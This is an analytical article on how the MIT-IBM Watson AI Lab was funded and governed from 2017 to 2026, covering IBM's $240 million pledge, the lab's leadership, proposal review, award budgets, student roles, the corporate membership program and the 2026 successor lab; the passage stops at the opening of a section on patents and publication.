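# How the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab was funded and run: governance, project selection and corporate membership

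## IBM's ten-year commitment and the people in charge

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab was a joint research laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the computer company IBM. It ran from September 2017 to April 2026 and funded artificial intelligence research conducted jointly by MIT professors and IBM scientists. IBM provided the founding money, pledging $240 million over ten years, and senior people from both institutions shared control. The lab's successor, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, has a web page titled *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* that lists lifetime totals of more than 210 funded projects, over 150 participating MIT faculty members and over 200 IBM researchers.

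L. Rafael Reif, then president of MIT, and John Kelly III, a senior vice president of IBM, launched the lab with a signing ceremony. In the announcement of 7 September 2017, carried on the MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences website, the partners promised to bring together more than 100 AI scientists, professors and students. They would work on the MIT campus and at IBM's existing research lab nearby in Kendall Square, Cambridge, next to the headquarters of the company's health and security businesses. The research was to cover new algorithms for learning and reasoning, the physics and hardware of AI (including quantum computing), applications in industries such as health care and cybersecurity, and ways to spread AI's economic benefits more widely.

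IBM had already started a multiyear collaboration on machine vision with MIT's brain and cognitive sciences department in 2016, and it had a five-year, $50 million project on AI and genomics with the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard. The new pledge averaged $24 million a year, more than twice the yearly rate of the Broad project. Anantha Chandrakasan, then MIT's new dean of engineering, told Axios that discussions about the pledge had begun only that summer.

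As the lab grew, its IBM staff needed more room. David Cox, the lab's IBM director, said in Xconomy's *New Deals May Double $240M Funding For MIT-IBM AI Lab, Director Says* that they planned to move a few blocks to 314 Main Street, a large MIT building then under construction. MIT scheduled the move for fall 2021, which would put the IBM team next to the MIT campus and the lab's MIT staff. The lab's progress report form for researchers, *MIT IBM Watson AI Lab Project Report* (2026), still had that address at the top.

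### What the $240 million was

According to the founding announcement, IBM planned to make a $240 million "investment" to create a lab in partnership with MIT, and the money would support scientists at both institutions. By that description, a good part of it would stay within IBM. Early press coverage could give the impression that all of it was going to MIT. Axios called the money a donation to MIT and, a sentence later, a ten-year grant.

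Less than two weeks later, on 20 September 2017, MIT News' *New leadership for MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*, an article about the lab's first MIT director, put the amount "dedicated to supporting MIT research" at $90 million, or 37.5% of the pledge. MIT News did not break down the remaining $150 million, but it was probably for the salaries of IBM's own researchers, their computing and their offices.

Even the $90 million is better described as funding for sponsored research than as a donation. A donor to a university generally gives up control of the money. Sponsored research is university work that an outside body pays for under an agreement that sets the budget, the reporting and the rights to the results. MIT treated the lab's projects this way, and in its report on AY2021 (the academic year from July 2020 to June 2021), it counted approximately 100 "sponsored-research projects" active in the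 lab each year.

That same report contains a spending figure that can be used to check the two readings against each other. The lab spent $9.4 million in AY2021, of which $8.1 million was for research that MIT administered in the professors' home departments, labs and centers. MIT did not itemize the remaining $1.3 million, but a remainder of that size is not surprising, since the lab also had to pay for administrative staff, events and student programs.

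The AY2021 total of $9.4 million is decent evidence that MIT's published share of $90 million covers the money passing through MIT, while IBM spent its larger portion on its own side. Spread evenly over ten years, $90 million comes to $9 million a year. The AY2021 total is 104% of that, and the department research alone is 90%. If IBM had given MIT the whole $240 million to spend evenly, MIT would have had $24 million a year. The AY2021 total is only about 39% of that, which would have put the lab far behind schedule in its fourth year.

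One year is weak evidence, though, and spending the year before was further from an even $9 million a year. In its AY2020 report, MIT gave the lab's research spending as $6.4 million, or 71% of that amount. The two years total $15.8 million, against $18 million on an even schedule. Neither partner promised equal installments, and one would expect a slower start from a lab that had to solicit proposals, choose projects and hire students before it could spend much. The two reports also use different labels. MIT described $5.2 million of the AY2020 total as "secondary sponsored research", which may or may not be the same category as the $8.1 million in departments a year later.

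The AY2021 total of $9.4 million may include money from the lab's corporate members, outside companies that pay to join. MIT did not separate their money from IBM's. By then the lab had signed up seven members, and MIT valued their agreements at a further $30 million, an eighth of IBM's pledge and far short of the doubling in Xconomy's headline. If the total includes some of the members' money, IBM contributed less than $9.4 million to MIT that year, and the close match with $9 million is partly coincidence. It is also unclear whether the $90 million was meant to include overhead, the share of a research budget that pays for buildings and administration.

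IBM also gave MIT non-cash support. MIT's AY2019 report records the donation of a supercomputer worth nearly $12 million and $800,000 in credits for IBM's cloud computing service. MIT listed both among the activities of the MIT Quest for Intelligence, a campus-wide research initiative, and did not connect either to the $240 million. If IBM counted the supercomputer toward its pledge, the machine would account for more than a year of MIT's even share; otherwise, IBM's support for AI research at MIT exceeded $240 million.

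The page of headline numbers in the lab's annual reports, from the *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022) to the *2023–2024 Annual Report* (2025), repeats the $240 million each year without giving annual spending. MIT's Reports to the President, the source of the AY2020 and AY2021 figures, are a better place to look for later years. The lab's chapter continues at least as far as Oliva's *Report to the President for year ended June 30, 2025* (2025), which has a section on industry research collaborations, the heading under which MIT gave the AY2021 total. Figures for two early years out of nearly nine are enough to show that MIT was not spending $24 million a year at that point, but not to establish what IBM had paid by the end.

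### Who held authority

MIT and IBM split the lab's leadership evenly. The chairs were senior executives of the two institutions. Below them, two directors, one from each institution, ran the lab. A steering committee with equal numbers from MIT and IBM advised on which projects to fund.

| Post | September 2017 | AY2021 | April 2026 (successor lab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT chair | Anantha Chandrakasan | Anantha Chandrakasan | Anantha Chandrakasan |
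| MIT co-chair | none named | Daniel Huttenlocher | Daniel Huttenlocher |
| IBM chair | Dario Gil | Dario Gil | Jay Gambetta |
| MIT director | Antonio Torralba | Aude Oliva | Aude Oliva |
| IBM director | not yet named | David Cox | David Cox |

The committee appears to have had less power in AY2021 than was planned in 2017. MIT News reported in 2017 that the two directors would co-chair a committee of MIT faculty and IBM researchers that would "review and select proposals for funding" and give the lab strategic direction. Four years later, MIT described an "advisory discussion" with the steering committee, followed by a ranking of the proposals and final decisions by the chairs. The partners may have moved the choice of projects from a committee of researchers to a few executives, or the chairs may always have had the final say and the 2017 article simplified the process. MIT called the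 AY2021 committee "new" but didn't explain what had happened to the old one.

The new committee had four members, with Torralba and Huttenlocher representing MIT. Torralba, a computer vision researcher, had been the lab's first MIT director and now headed the faculty in artificial intelligence and decision-making. Huttenlocher was dean of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. IBM's members were Lisa Amini, director of IBM Research Cambridge, and Jeffrey Welser, an IBM Research vice president who directed a lab at Almaden and was responsible for the company's labs in Australia, China and Japan. All four held management posts, though they had research backgrounds and MIT described them as "researchers".

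The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's 2020–21 brochure lists Huttenlocher as MIT co-chair, which would put him both on the body that gave advice and among the people who received it. MIT's AY2021 report names only Chandrakasan and Gil as chairs, so he may have taken the title late in that period. Titles were used loosely in any case, and MIT's later article *Creating AI that matters* (2025) calls both Chandrakasan and Huttenlocher co-chairs.

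The committee of two MIT and two IBM members could split evenly, but its role was advisory, so a split would not block a decision. A disagreement between the chairs would be more serious, and none of the announcements or reports describing the lab's governance gives a rule for resolving one. MIT had two chairs to IBM's one, but nothing indicates that the chairs voted. The agreement the partners signed in 2017 may well contain such a rule, but no public copy has surfaced. Without one, IBM's control of the founding money would presumably have given its chair considerable weight in a dispute, even though the chairs had equivalent titles.

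Some of the lab's leaders did research with its money. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2022–2023 Annual Report* (2023) lists Chandrakasan as the MIT researcher on a project on using machine learning to design AI chips, and Oliva as the MIT researcher on another on models that combine images, video and language. The lab's *2021–2022 Annual Report* (2022) also lists Oliva on a video-understanding project. Their involvement is not surprising, since MIT chose working scientists to lead the lab and both had long research records in those fields. But the chairs made the final awards, and MIT's AY2021 description of the review also mentions no procedure for a proposal from a chair or a director. MIT's general rules on conflicts of interest may have covered such cases.

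### The lab's place within MIT

Within IBM, the lab belonged to IBM Research. Its position at MIT was less clear. Chandrakasan oversaw it from the start as dean of the School of Engineering. In AY2019 MIT reported on the lab in the chapter on the Quest for Intelligence, and a year later MIT called it a "founding Quest affiliate". By MIT's later account, however, the lab had already joined the Schwarzman College of Computing in spring 2019, as one of six independent research units. The Quest moved into the college in January 2020, which may explain why the reports overlap.

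The lab kept its tie to the School of Engineering after joining the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. In a note to its organization chart, the college's *Impact Report 2021–2022* describes the lab as joint with the school. That probably explains why the top of the leadership table is uneven, since two MIT deans had a stake in the lab and each held a chair's title.

Chandrakasan kept his post through two promotions. He also became chief innovation and strategy officer, and by October 2025 he was provost, the university's chief academic officer. Cox, who was IBM director by AY2019, stayed on as well. The other posts changed hands, and public documents date the changes only to within several months.

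Torralba became the lab's MIT director on 20 September 2017. He was still leading the lab with Cox in the AY2019 report, but Oliva had replaced him by the AY2020 report. The change most likely happened in January 2020, when he gave up the directorship of the Quest for his faculty post and Oliva became one of the Quest's three co-directors. However, MIT gave that date only for the Quest and did not say when the lab's director changed. Oliva, a senior research scientist who works on natural and artificial intelligence, also became the college's director of strategic industry engagement, so the same person handled the lab's MIT side and much of the college's business with companies.

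Gil served longer as IBM chair. He started as IBM's vice president for AI and quantum computing, rose to director of IBM Research, and was still listed as chair in the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's report on 2023–24, published in January 2025. By 21 October 2025, MIT was quoting Sriram Raghavan, IBM Research's vice president for AI, as chair. When the partners launched the successor lab in April 2026, they named Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, as chair. If the January report was up to date, Gil left the post during 2025. Raghavan left it in the six months or so before the launch.

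### The successor lab

On 29 April 2026, about sixteen months before the ten years were up, the partners replaced the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab with the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. They presented the change as an evolution. In their joint announcement, MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*, they said they made the change because AI had entered mainstream use and quantum computing was approaching practical value.

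The new program is closer to IBM's publicly stated priorities in computing. In 2017 quantum computing was one part of the research area on the physics of AI. It is now one of three areas, alongside AI and algorithms, and the announcement links it to IBM's plan to deliver an error-correcting quantum computer by 2029. None of the three areas corresponds to the 2017 area on sharing AI's economic benefits, though individual projects on that subject could still fit under AI.

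Most of the people stayed. Chandrakasan and Huttenlocher kept their posts on the MIT side, Gambetta chairs for IBM, and Oliva and Cox remain the directors. The partners added a layer of area leads, again in pairs:

- **AI:** Jacob Andreas of MIT and Kenney Ng of IBM, who is also the lab's science program manager.
- **Algorithms:** Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT and Vasileios Kalantzis of IBM.
- **Quantum:** Aram Harrow of MIT and Hanhee Paik of IBM.

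The successor, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, describes its leads on its *Who we are* page as guiding the lab alongside the chairs and directors. The page lists no steering committee. The leads may have taken over the committee's advisory work, which would return active researchers to the role the 2017 plan gave them, but MIT and IBM have not described how the leads take part in awards.

The two launches differ most on money. The 2017 announcement gave the sum and the term in its opening sentence. The 2026 joint announcement contains no dollar figure, and its only hint of a term is a remark by Provost Chandrakasan, who spoke of "our work together over the next 10 years" and looked forward to "another decade of impact". That could reflect a new ten-year agreement, or it could be routine publicity. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM also did not explain what became of the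 2017 pledge. If IBM had spent evenly from September 2017, it would have spent about $207 million by the 2026 launch, leaving about $33 million, of which roughly $12 million would have been MIT's.

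## How joint projects are proposed, chosen and staffed

The lab awarded research funding through calls for proposals. MIT professors seeking funding needed collaborators at IBM, and the lab held events where the two sides could meet. In April 2021, more than 300 MIT and IBM researchers attended its online poster session and open house.

### Review and selection in AY2021

Experts from MIT and IBM reviewed proposals before they reached the steering committee and the chairs, according to MIT's AY2021 report. MIT did not say who ranked the proposals or how often the chairs departed from the ranking, so it is hard to tell how much the expert reviews counted.

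According to the same report, the lab solicited more than 330 proposals in its first four years and awarded 125 grants to 24 of MIT's departments, labs and centers. The success rate was therefore at most about 38%, and probably lower. A year earlier, MIT had also reported more than 330 proposals, but only 93 grants, or 28%. The lab is unlikely to have made 32 more grants without receiving a good number of new proposals, so MIT most likely updated the grant count but not the proposal count. If applicants in the fourth year succeeded about as often as earlier ones, they submitted roughly 110 proposals, and the four-year rate was also about 28%.

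The lab funded both single-year and multiyear projects, though MIT did not say how many of each, or whether multiyear projects needed annual approval. Two of the 41 projects that began in AY2021 were "signature projects", MIT's name for large, long-term bets on new concepts. One team wanted to build linguistic rules into AI models, because only about a dozen of the world's nearly 7,000 languages have enough training data for machine learning. The other team was combining deep learning with symbolic programs, which carry built-in knowledge, to create AI agents that learn cumulatively. MIT did not state a budget or duration for either project. The project on symbolic programs was still in the lab's portfolio a year later.

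The lab could also run a call on a single subject at short notice. In spring 2020 it asked for AI projects on COVID-19 and its social and economic consequences. It funded ten, all led by MIT researchers, out of the 50 projects it launched that academic year. Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, a materials scientist, planned to search for existing drugs that might treat the disease. Markus Buehler and Benedetto Marelli, both civil engineers, proposed to design proteins that would stop the virus from binding to human cells. They would use a protein-folding method they already had from an earlier discovery, a food coating made of honeybee silk. The Quest for Intelligence, by contrast, had to delay a call of its own when the campus shut down that March.

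### The successor lab's 2026 call

By August 2025 the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab was funding projects one year at a time. Its *Project Proposal* (2025), a template for applicants, allowed two to five pages for the research plan and required the work to end by 31 August 2026. Researchers could apply to renew a project if they described its progress. They did not need a budget table at that stage, only a short justification of the spending. The lab's example was one graduate student for the fall and spring, two weeks of summer pay for the professor and a trip to a conference.

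The successor lab, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, kept the one-year limit when it opened its first call on 4 May 2026, five days after its launch. Under its *Call for Proposals*, every project must be led by a principal investigator (PI) at MIT and another at IBM. Only MIT and IBM personnel can be on the team. Kenney Ng of IBM helps applicants who lack a counterpart find one.

Applicants had six weeks, until 15 June, to submit a five-page plan with technical details, milestones and deliverables. The successor lab expected budgets of $150,000 to $300,000 per project and this time asked for a full budget table. Teams that had held an earlier award also had to report the papers, patents and presentations it produced. Decisions were due on 17 August and research was to start on 1 September, which left two weeks for paperwork. Only winning proposals go through MIT's research administration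 office.

The successor lab, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, expects to hold two calls for proposals a year. Its *Project Proposal* template also allows projects to start on 1 January 2027, presumably for the second round.

Researchers who win an award must appear at occasional events such as demonstrations, write a final report of three to five pages on results, impacts and next steps, and help review submissions to the calls. In AY2021 MIT said that experts on the two teams did the reviews, so the 2026 reviewing rule may only put an existing practice in writing. Under this rule, award holders may judge colleagues who compete with them for money in a later round. That is common in peer review, but the call includes no rule on conflicts of interest.

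The 2026 applicants learned from the call when they would hear back, but not who would rank the proposals or whether the chairs still had the final say.

Neither MIT's AY2021 description nor the 2026 call gives selection criteria. The successor lab asks for enough information for "an informed evaluation" but doesn't say how it weighs scientific novelty against usefulness to IBM, or whether it favors new projects over continuing ones. In October 2025, MIT wrote that most of that year's projects were aimed at features or products for IBM, the corporate members or real-world applications. This suggests that practical value probably helped a proposal, although professors may have been drawn to such problems anyway.

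### What a $150,000 award pays for

An award of $150,000 covers one doctoral student's pay, tuition and overhead for a year, with some money left over.

MIT's *FAQ* on graduate support lists a doctoral research assistant's stipend as $51,226 for the year from June 2025. The graduate student union has since negotiated a 3.5% raise for 2026, with back pay, which brings the stipend to about $53,019 (MIT GSU, *bargaining updates*). Okoli's *MIT/Harvard strike scorecard* (2026) reports that the workers ratified the contract in November.

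MIT's *Schedule of Fees 2026-2027* (2026) lists tuition of $66,720 for the fall and spring terms. MIT subsidizes 55% of that for research assistants on sponsored projects, and the project pays the other 45%. MIT's central budget covers summer tuition for students working on a thesis, according to MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026).

MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* page lists a provisional on-campus overhead rate of 62% for the year to June 2027, which MIT also applies to industry-sponsored research. MIT does not charge overhead on tuition under federal awards, and the example assumes the same for the lab's awards.

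| One doctoral student for 12 months | Cost to the project |
|---|---|
| Stipend | $53,019 |
| Overhead, 62% of the stipend | $32,872 |
| Tuition, 45% of $66,720 | $30,024 |
| **Total** | **$115,915** |

That leaves $34,085 of a $150,000 award. Overhead also applies to most other spending, so the remainder covers about $21,000 of expenses such as summer pay and travel. If MIT did charge overhead on tuition, the student would cost about $134,500, and the award would still support only one. An award of $300,000 supports two students under either assumption.

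Projects run in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), where several of the lab's professors work, have less money to spare because they carry a further charge of 9.9% on salaries and wages, listed in Woodbury's *Interdepartmental Laboratory Allocation Rates FY2027*. Applicants also had to write their budgets in June, months before MIT and the union agreed on pay, so anyone who used the old stipend would be about $2,900 short per student.

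MIT's subsidy is worth $36,696 per student. Without it, one student would cost $152,611, more than the minimum award. So MIT bears part of the cost of research that IBM sponsors. MIT's central budget is cutting its contribution to the subsidy through fiscal year 2028, and schools and departments have to make up the difference.

The award doesn't show IBM's full cost for a project either. The call's budget rules cover the MIT team's spending but not the cost of the IBM researchers' time or any computing IBM provides.

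### Students and joint supervision

Many of the lab's students had one mentor at MIT and another at IBM. In June 2021 the lab awarded research assistantships for a full academic year to six master of engineering students, each of whom would write a thesis on a lab-funded project under an MIT professor and an IBM researcher. That spring it had also picked four students for remote internships with IBM's Cambridge lab. They came from 6A, a program in MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department that lets students work on an industry project while they complete a thesis.

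The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Annual Report* for 2023–24 describes a project to speed up the detection of financial fraud by Samuel Mitchell, a master's student mentored by Julian Shun of MIT and Yada Zhu of IBM. Transactions can be drawn as a graph, a network in which each payment links two accounts. An existing algorithm, TG Editor, cleans up such graphs by filling in missing data and removing noise. Mitchell used synthetic data to test faster ways of finding similar points in the graph, so that the algorithm could handle tens of millions of links without delay. Mitchell found that a different measure of similarity, the dot product, would better capture the graph's many types of point and help expose fraudulent relationships. The topic is typical of the lab's joint projects because it gives MIT an algorithms problem and has an obvious use for banks.

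Doctoral students worked under similar arrangements. Jessy Han, mentored by Devavrat Shah of MIT and Kristjan Greenewald of IBM, adapted a statistical method from health care to study what affects whether and when people reoffend after leaving prison. Some students also moved between the two institutions through the lab. Ching-Yun Ko interned with the lab and twice more with IBM before joining IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. Seungwook Han moved from a job as an IBM research engineer to graduate research at MIT.

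Most undergraduates joined through MIT's Undergraduate Research Opportunities Program (UROP) or its more intensive version, SuperUROP. The lab paid for 30 UROP and five SuperUROP projects in academic year 2021. It also hosted summer interns, and in 2025 it started a formal internship program, which its directors hoped would bring IBM's open-source models and tools into the classroom.

MIT counted 91 undergraduates funded by mid-2021, and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Annual Report* for 2021–22 gave a total of roughly 100. But in October 2025 MIT gave a lower combined figure, just over 70 young researchers, for UROP, 6A and the new internships. That figure presumably covers only recent years, or only students whom the lab's own staff mentored. The lab had also supported more than 110 student theses by 2023–24, and MIT now gives a lifetime total of more than 500 students and postdoctoral scholars.

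### What early-career faculty say they gained

In March 2026 MIT News published interviews with five professors who had joined the lab's projects early in their MIT careers. The same text appears on the MIT AeroAstro website as *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab seed to signal*. Jacob Andreas, who works on natural language processing, said that a joint project on languages with little training data was "the thing that let me launch my lab."

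Andreas needed much more computing power when the field turned to large language models, and the lab had it. Yoon Kim, a former MIT-IBM postdoc who became a professor, called the combination of intellectual support and computing "completely transformative". Chuchu Fan, a roboticist, said that the group's work on language model reasoning would have been impossible without IBM.

Justin Solomon, whose group studies geometry, valued the ability of IBM's researchers to turn messy engineering problems into mathematics that the group could work on. Faez Ahmed, a mechanical engineer, co-leads a team with two IBM researchers on mechanical linkage design, which includes problems that had seemed almost unsolvable.

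MIT was writing about its own lab and chose five people for whom the arrangement had worked. Andreas now has a post in the successor lab. The five include no applicant whom the lab turned down and no professor who found a one-year award too short to build a group on. Still, the accounts are specific about what the professors received, and access to computing would be a substantial benefit on top of an award that pays for one or two students.

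### Counting the projects

MIT and the lab published project totals throughout the lab's life, but in different units.

| Period | New projects | Total since 2017 | Active projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AY2020 | 50 | 93 grants | not given |
| AY2021 | 41 | 125 grants | about 100 |
| 2021–22 report | 30 | not given | more than 80 |
| 2023–24 report | not given | not given | 55 |
| April 2026 | not given | over 210 projects | not given |

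The 41 new projects of AY2021 and the 93 earlier grants add up to 134, nine more than MIT reported, so a "grant" and a "project" were evidently not the same thing. Some of the 41 may have continued earlier grants, or corporate members may have paid for them separately.

The lifetime total of 210 also seems low. It is only about 85 more than the mid-2021 count of 125 grants, and the 30 projects in the 2021–22 report would account for many of those. That leaves about 55 new projects for the last three and a half years, or roughly 16 a year. At that rate, the lab could have kept 55 projects active at once only if the typical project lasted more than three years. Renewals would explain this, if the lab counted a renewed project only once. Alternatively, the total may leave out projects that the earlier counts included.

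The lab may have kept spending as much even as its active projects fell from about 100 to 55. In AY2021 MIT's departments spent $8.1 million of the lab's money, or about $81,000 per active project. At the same level of spending, 55 projects would have averaged about $147,000, close to the $150,000 at the low end of the 2026 call's range. Part of any increase per project would have gone to overhead, since MIT's on-campus rate rose from 51.8% in fiscal year 2021 to 59% in 2024 and 62% in 2026.

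## The corporate membership program

From September 2019, companies other than IBM could pay to join the lab and have researchers work on their problems. Cox and Torralba (2019), then the lab's two directors, announced the program in an IBM Research blog post on the lab's second anniversary. The first four members were Boston Scientific, which makes medical devices; Nexplore, the digital arm of the Spanish construction group Grupo ACS; Refinitiv, which provides financial data; and Samsung.

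The lab wanted more money for research. Cox told Xconomy that the members' contributions would let it "substantially increase the scale of the investment we make in MIT." The lab also wanted practical problems to work on, and companies had many of them.

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's 2020–21 report included comments from some of the companies. Yves Gorat Stommel of Evonik, a German chemicals company that joined later, said it had compared several research programs before choosing the lab for its researchers, broad range of projects and flexible terms. Shelly Kalms of the Australian gas company Woodside said the team had made an effort to understand Woodside's business and technology plans. Praise is to be expected in the lab's own report, but Stommel's comment shows that the lab had to compete with other research programs for corporate money.

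### Who joined and what they wanted

In 2019 Boston Scientific hoped to use AI to meet patients' unmet needs, in fields from cardiology to urology. Nexplore wanted to improve construction, for example by monitoring the quality of concrete. Refinitiv was interested in projects that could benefit its customers. One project used knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of links, to spot surprises in financial forecasts. Another aimed to bring machine learning products to market faster. Cox and Torralba gave no aim for Samsung.

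By mid-2021 the lab had seven members. The London Stock Exchange Group, which had bought Refinitiv that January, appears on MIT's list in its place, so the program had gained three companies in just under two years. MIT gave a short description of what each member wanted:

| Member | Business | Aim in AY2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Scientific | medical devices | run its operations more efficiently |
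| Nexplore | construction technology | take the guesswork out of monitoring construction |
| Samsung | electronics | improve AI that runs on devices instead of in data centers |
| London Stock Exchange Group | financial markets and data | use data to serve customers better |
| Wells Fargo | banking | use data more efficiently in finance |
| Woodside | natural gas | develop an "auto-pilot" for liquefied gas plants |
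| Evonik | specialty chemicals | digitize chemistry research |

Boston Scientific's stated aim had moved from patients to operations, and its first public result with the lab was about factories. The members came from different industries, except for two in finance, a bank and a stock exchange group, which are not close competitors. The lack of close competition probably made it easier for members to discuss their problems at shared events.

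### What members paid

The lab did not publish its fees, and Cox declined to give Xconomy any figures. The best evidence is the $30 million that MIT reported for the seven members, an average of about $4.3 million each. Members probably paid quite different amounts, since MIT described the program as "multitier".

MIT also did not say how many years the agreements covered. Together, the members would have paid about $10 million a year over three years, or about $6 million a year over five. IBM's pledge averaged $24 million a year.

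In 2019 Cox had hoped for much more, telling Xconomy that as the program grew, it might as much as double the $240 million that IBM had pledged. But he said the lab wanted "a relatively small number in deep, deep engagements," unlike some other membership programs, where companies pay very little and everybody joins.

These two goals were hard to combine. The lab would have needed 56 agreements at $4.3 million each to raise $240 million. With only seven members, each would have had to pay about $34 million. Renewals could have closed part of the gap, and Cox had presented the doubling as a possibility, not a target.

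The fees seem to have paid for more than the MIT research on a member's own projects. Each member had between one and five active projects in AY2021. At that year's average of about $81,000 in MIT spending per project, five projects would have cost about $405,000. A member paying $4.3 million over five years would have contributed about $857,000 a year, roughly twice that. Members' projects may have cost more than the average, but some of the money probably went to IBM's engineers or to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's general research. The lab invited companies to "co-invest in the Lab" rather than to commission particular projects.

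### What members got

Work with a member began with a business problem. The lab's staff ran workshops with the company to define a "use case", a specific task that AI might improve. They then looked for research that could help and agreed on the project's scope and goals. Members could also choose projects from the lab's existing portfolio.

Each of the seven members had one to five projects, so together they had between 7 and 35 of the roughly 100 projects active in AY2021. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's 2021–22 report, members could direct a project toward their own use cases and data. The company's own data mattered because a model that works on a standard academic dataset may fail on, say, photographs of that company's products. During the project, the researchers shared code with the member, held regular office hours and reviewed progress.

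If the research looked promising, engineers helped the company build a prototype. MIT specified in AY2021 that IBM's software engineering team would provide tools tailored to each member's business. University research groups rarely have engineers to spare for this kind of work, so this help may have been one of the main reasons to join the lab instead of sponsoring a professor directly.

Members could also send their own employees. In 2019 they could send a "scholar in residence" to work alongside IBM's researchers, and by 2021–22 the lab was placing members' staff on project teams with researchers from MIT and IBM. Umanga Poudel, a data scientist at Boston Scientific and one of its "AI Scholars", said in the lab's 2020–21 report that the collaboration helped the scholars keep up with their field.

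The lab held monthly seminars for other employees in 2020–21, mainly for people with some technical background. The following year it ran seven online on AI, quantum computing and scientific discovery, and by 2022–23 members could suggest topics. The lab also held events for executives. At an industry showcase in May 2022, members met the research teams to assess their projects, and the MIT economist Neil Thompson discussed the money, computing and staff that companies need to put AI to use.

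Members also had access to MIT students. The lab offered them targeted recruiting on campus and chances to meet computer science students. Some graduate students worked on members' problems as part of their research, which gave the companies time to assess possible recruits.

Members also received licenses to selected inventions and could comment on projects proposed for funding. At the April 2021 open house, the lab showed them proposals for the next year. MIT does not mention these comments in its account of the ordinary review, so it is unclear how much they influenced the awards.

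### Projects for members

The lab published seven case studies of work for its members in its annual reports from 2021–22 to 2023–24. It reported the results itself and did not name the members involved.

One member wanted to use cameras and image recognition to inspect its products. With conventional methods, it would have had to train hundreds of models, one for each product line, and the cost would have wiped out the savings from automation. The lab's researchers instead used transfer learning, which let them use a model trained on one product line as the starting point for another line's model.

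According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, the research prototype needed 70% less training data than a conventional model. It took 16 months to reach a pilot on the member's production line, where the technique was also more accurate than traditional methods. The 70% figure is for the prototype and may not apply to the pilot. The lab did not say how much more accurate the technique was or give a figure for savings, although cost was the reason for the project.

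The member was almost certainly Boston Scientific. According to MIT's AY2021 report, the company and the lab presented a case study on transfer learning for factory inspections at IBM's Think conference in May 2021. The timing also fits, since 16 months after the membership program launched would be January 2021.

A later project dealt with stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed blood vessels. A stent that is too small can lead to a blood clot, and one too large can tear the vessel. Doctors can measure the vessel with an ultrasound probe placed inside it, but they mostly judge the images by eye. The lab developed a neural network that traces the vessel's inner wall on each image. To make the tracing more precise, the researchers combined image recognition with information about geometry, changes over time and known stent diameters.

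The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab reported the following errors in the vessel's measured diameter, for images it classed as normal:

| Error no larger than | Share of normal images |
|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 66% |
| 0.5 mm | 84% |
| 0.75 mm | 90% |

One normal image in ten was therefore off by more than 0.75 mm. The lab wrote that a fraction of a millimeter can determine whether a procedure succeeds, so a doctor would still have to check the measurements. The lab also claimed a 200% improvement over the best existing methods at tracing normal vessels, but did not name those methods or say how it measured the improvement. It did not report any use on patients.

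The largest financial figure is a prediction from a project on health care supply chains. The lab built a model that forecast demand and planned inventory in a single step. Near-term forecasts for the product families in the pilot became 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate. The lab predicted that a full-scale system would save the member more than $20 million a year by reducing spare stock, which would be a very good return on an average membership.

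Boston Scientific was the only medical company among the seven members in AY2021, so it may well have been the member in all three of these projects, although it could also have been a medical company that joined later. If it was Boston Scientific, the lab's best-documented results are weaker evidence of what a typical member got.

In other cases the lab stopped at an earlier stage. Researchers searched one member's past data for the reasons it was losing customers. This is difficult because the customers most likely to leave often get the most help from sales staff, so the help can appear to cause the departures. After 13 months the lab had a prototype and a list of 175 possible marketing measures, ranked by estimated effect. The lab did not report whether the member tried any of them or kept more customers as a result.

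MIT's website for the successor lab gives a lifetime total of 54 innovations that industry members "put to use". It does not explain what counts as an innovation or as use, so the total might include a ranked list of marketing ideas as well as software running in a factory.

### Membership after 2021

The lab stopped listing its members in its annual reports after 2020–21, so it is unclear how many of the seven stayed or which companies replaced any that left. The program continued, though. In the 2022–23 report, the directors thanked each member company for its continued investment, and that spring the lab held another industry showcase, this one focused on generative AI.

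A year later, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab reported that members had co-funded more than 80 projects. That must be a running total, because the lab had only 55 active projects at the time. If both counts define a project the same way, members co-funded more than a third of the roughly 210 projects that the lab funded over its lifetime. However, "co-funded" could mean anything from a small contribution to most of the budget.

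The program was still running in 2025. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) links to a page for that year's member day. In April, the lab used its progress report form, *Project Report* (2025), to ask researchers "participating in the Member Program" to describe the member's use case and their progress on it. MIT was still writing about projects for corporate members in October 2025.

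It is much less certain whether the successor lab has a membership program. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM did not mention one when they launched the lab in April 2026. Part of their announcement matches the website's summary of the old lab almost word for word, but without the sentence about the 54 innovations. They did promise to expand the "ecosystem of collaborators" around Boston, which could include companies but could equally mean universities and hospitals.

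The website of the successor lab, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, suggests the same. Its *Inside the lab* page mentions innovations for corporate members only as a past achievement. Its *Membership* page is a collection of links to old articles, including the 2019 launch announcement and pieces on Refinitiv and Wells Fargo, with no list of current members and no invitation to join.

MIT and IBM have not announced that the program is over, and agreements signed with the old lab may still be in force. But the successor lab's first call limited project teams to MIT and IBM personnel, so a member could not place its own staff on a team the way Boston Scientific had.

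## Patents, publication and the sponsors' influence on research

When MIT and IBM founded the lab, they promised that its scientists would publish their work and contribute to open-source releases. In the announcement carried by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they also made it "a distinct objective" to encourage MIT faculty and students to start companies based on the lab's inventions.

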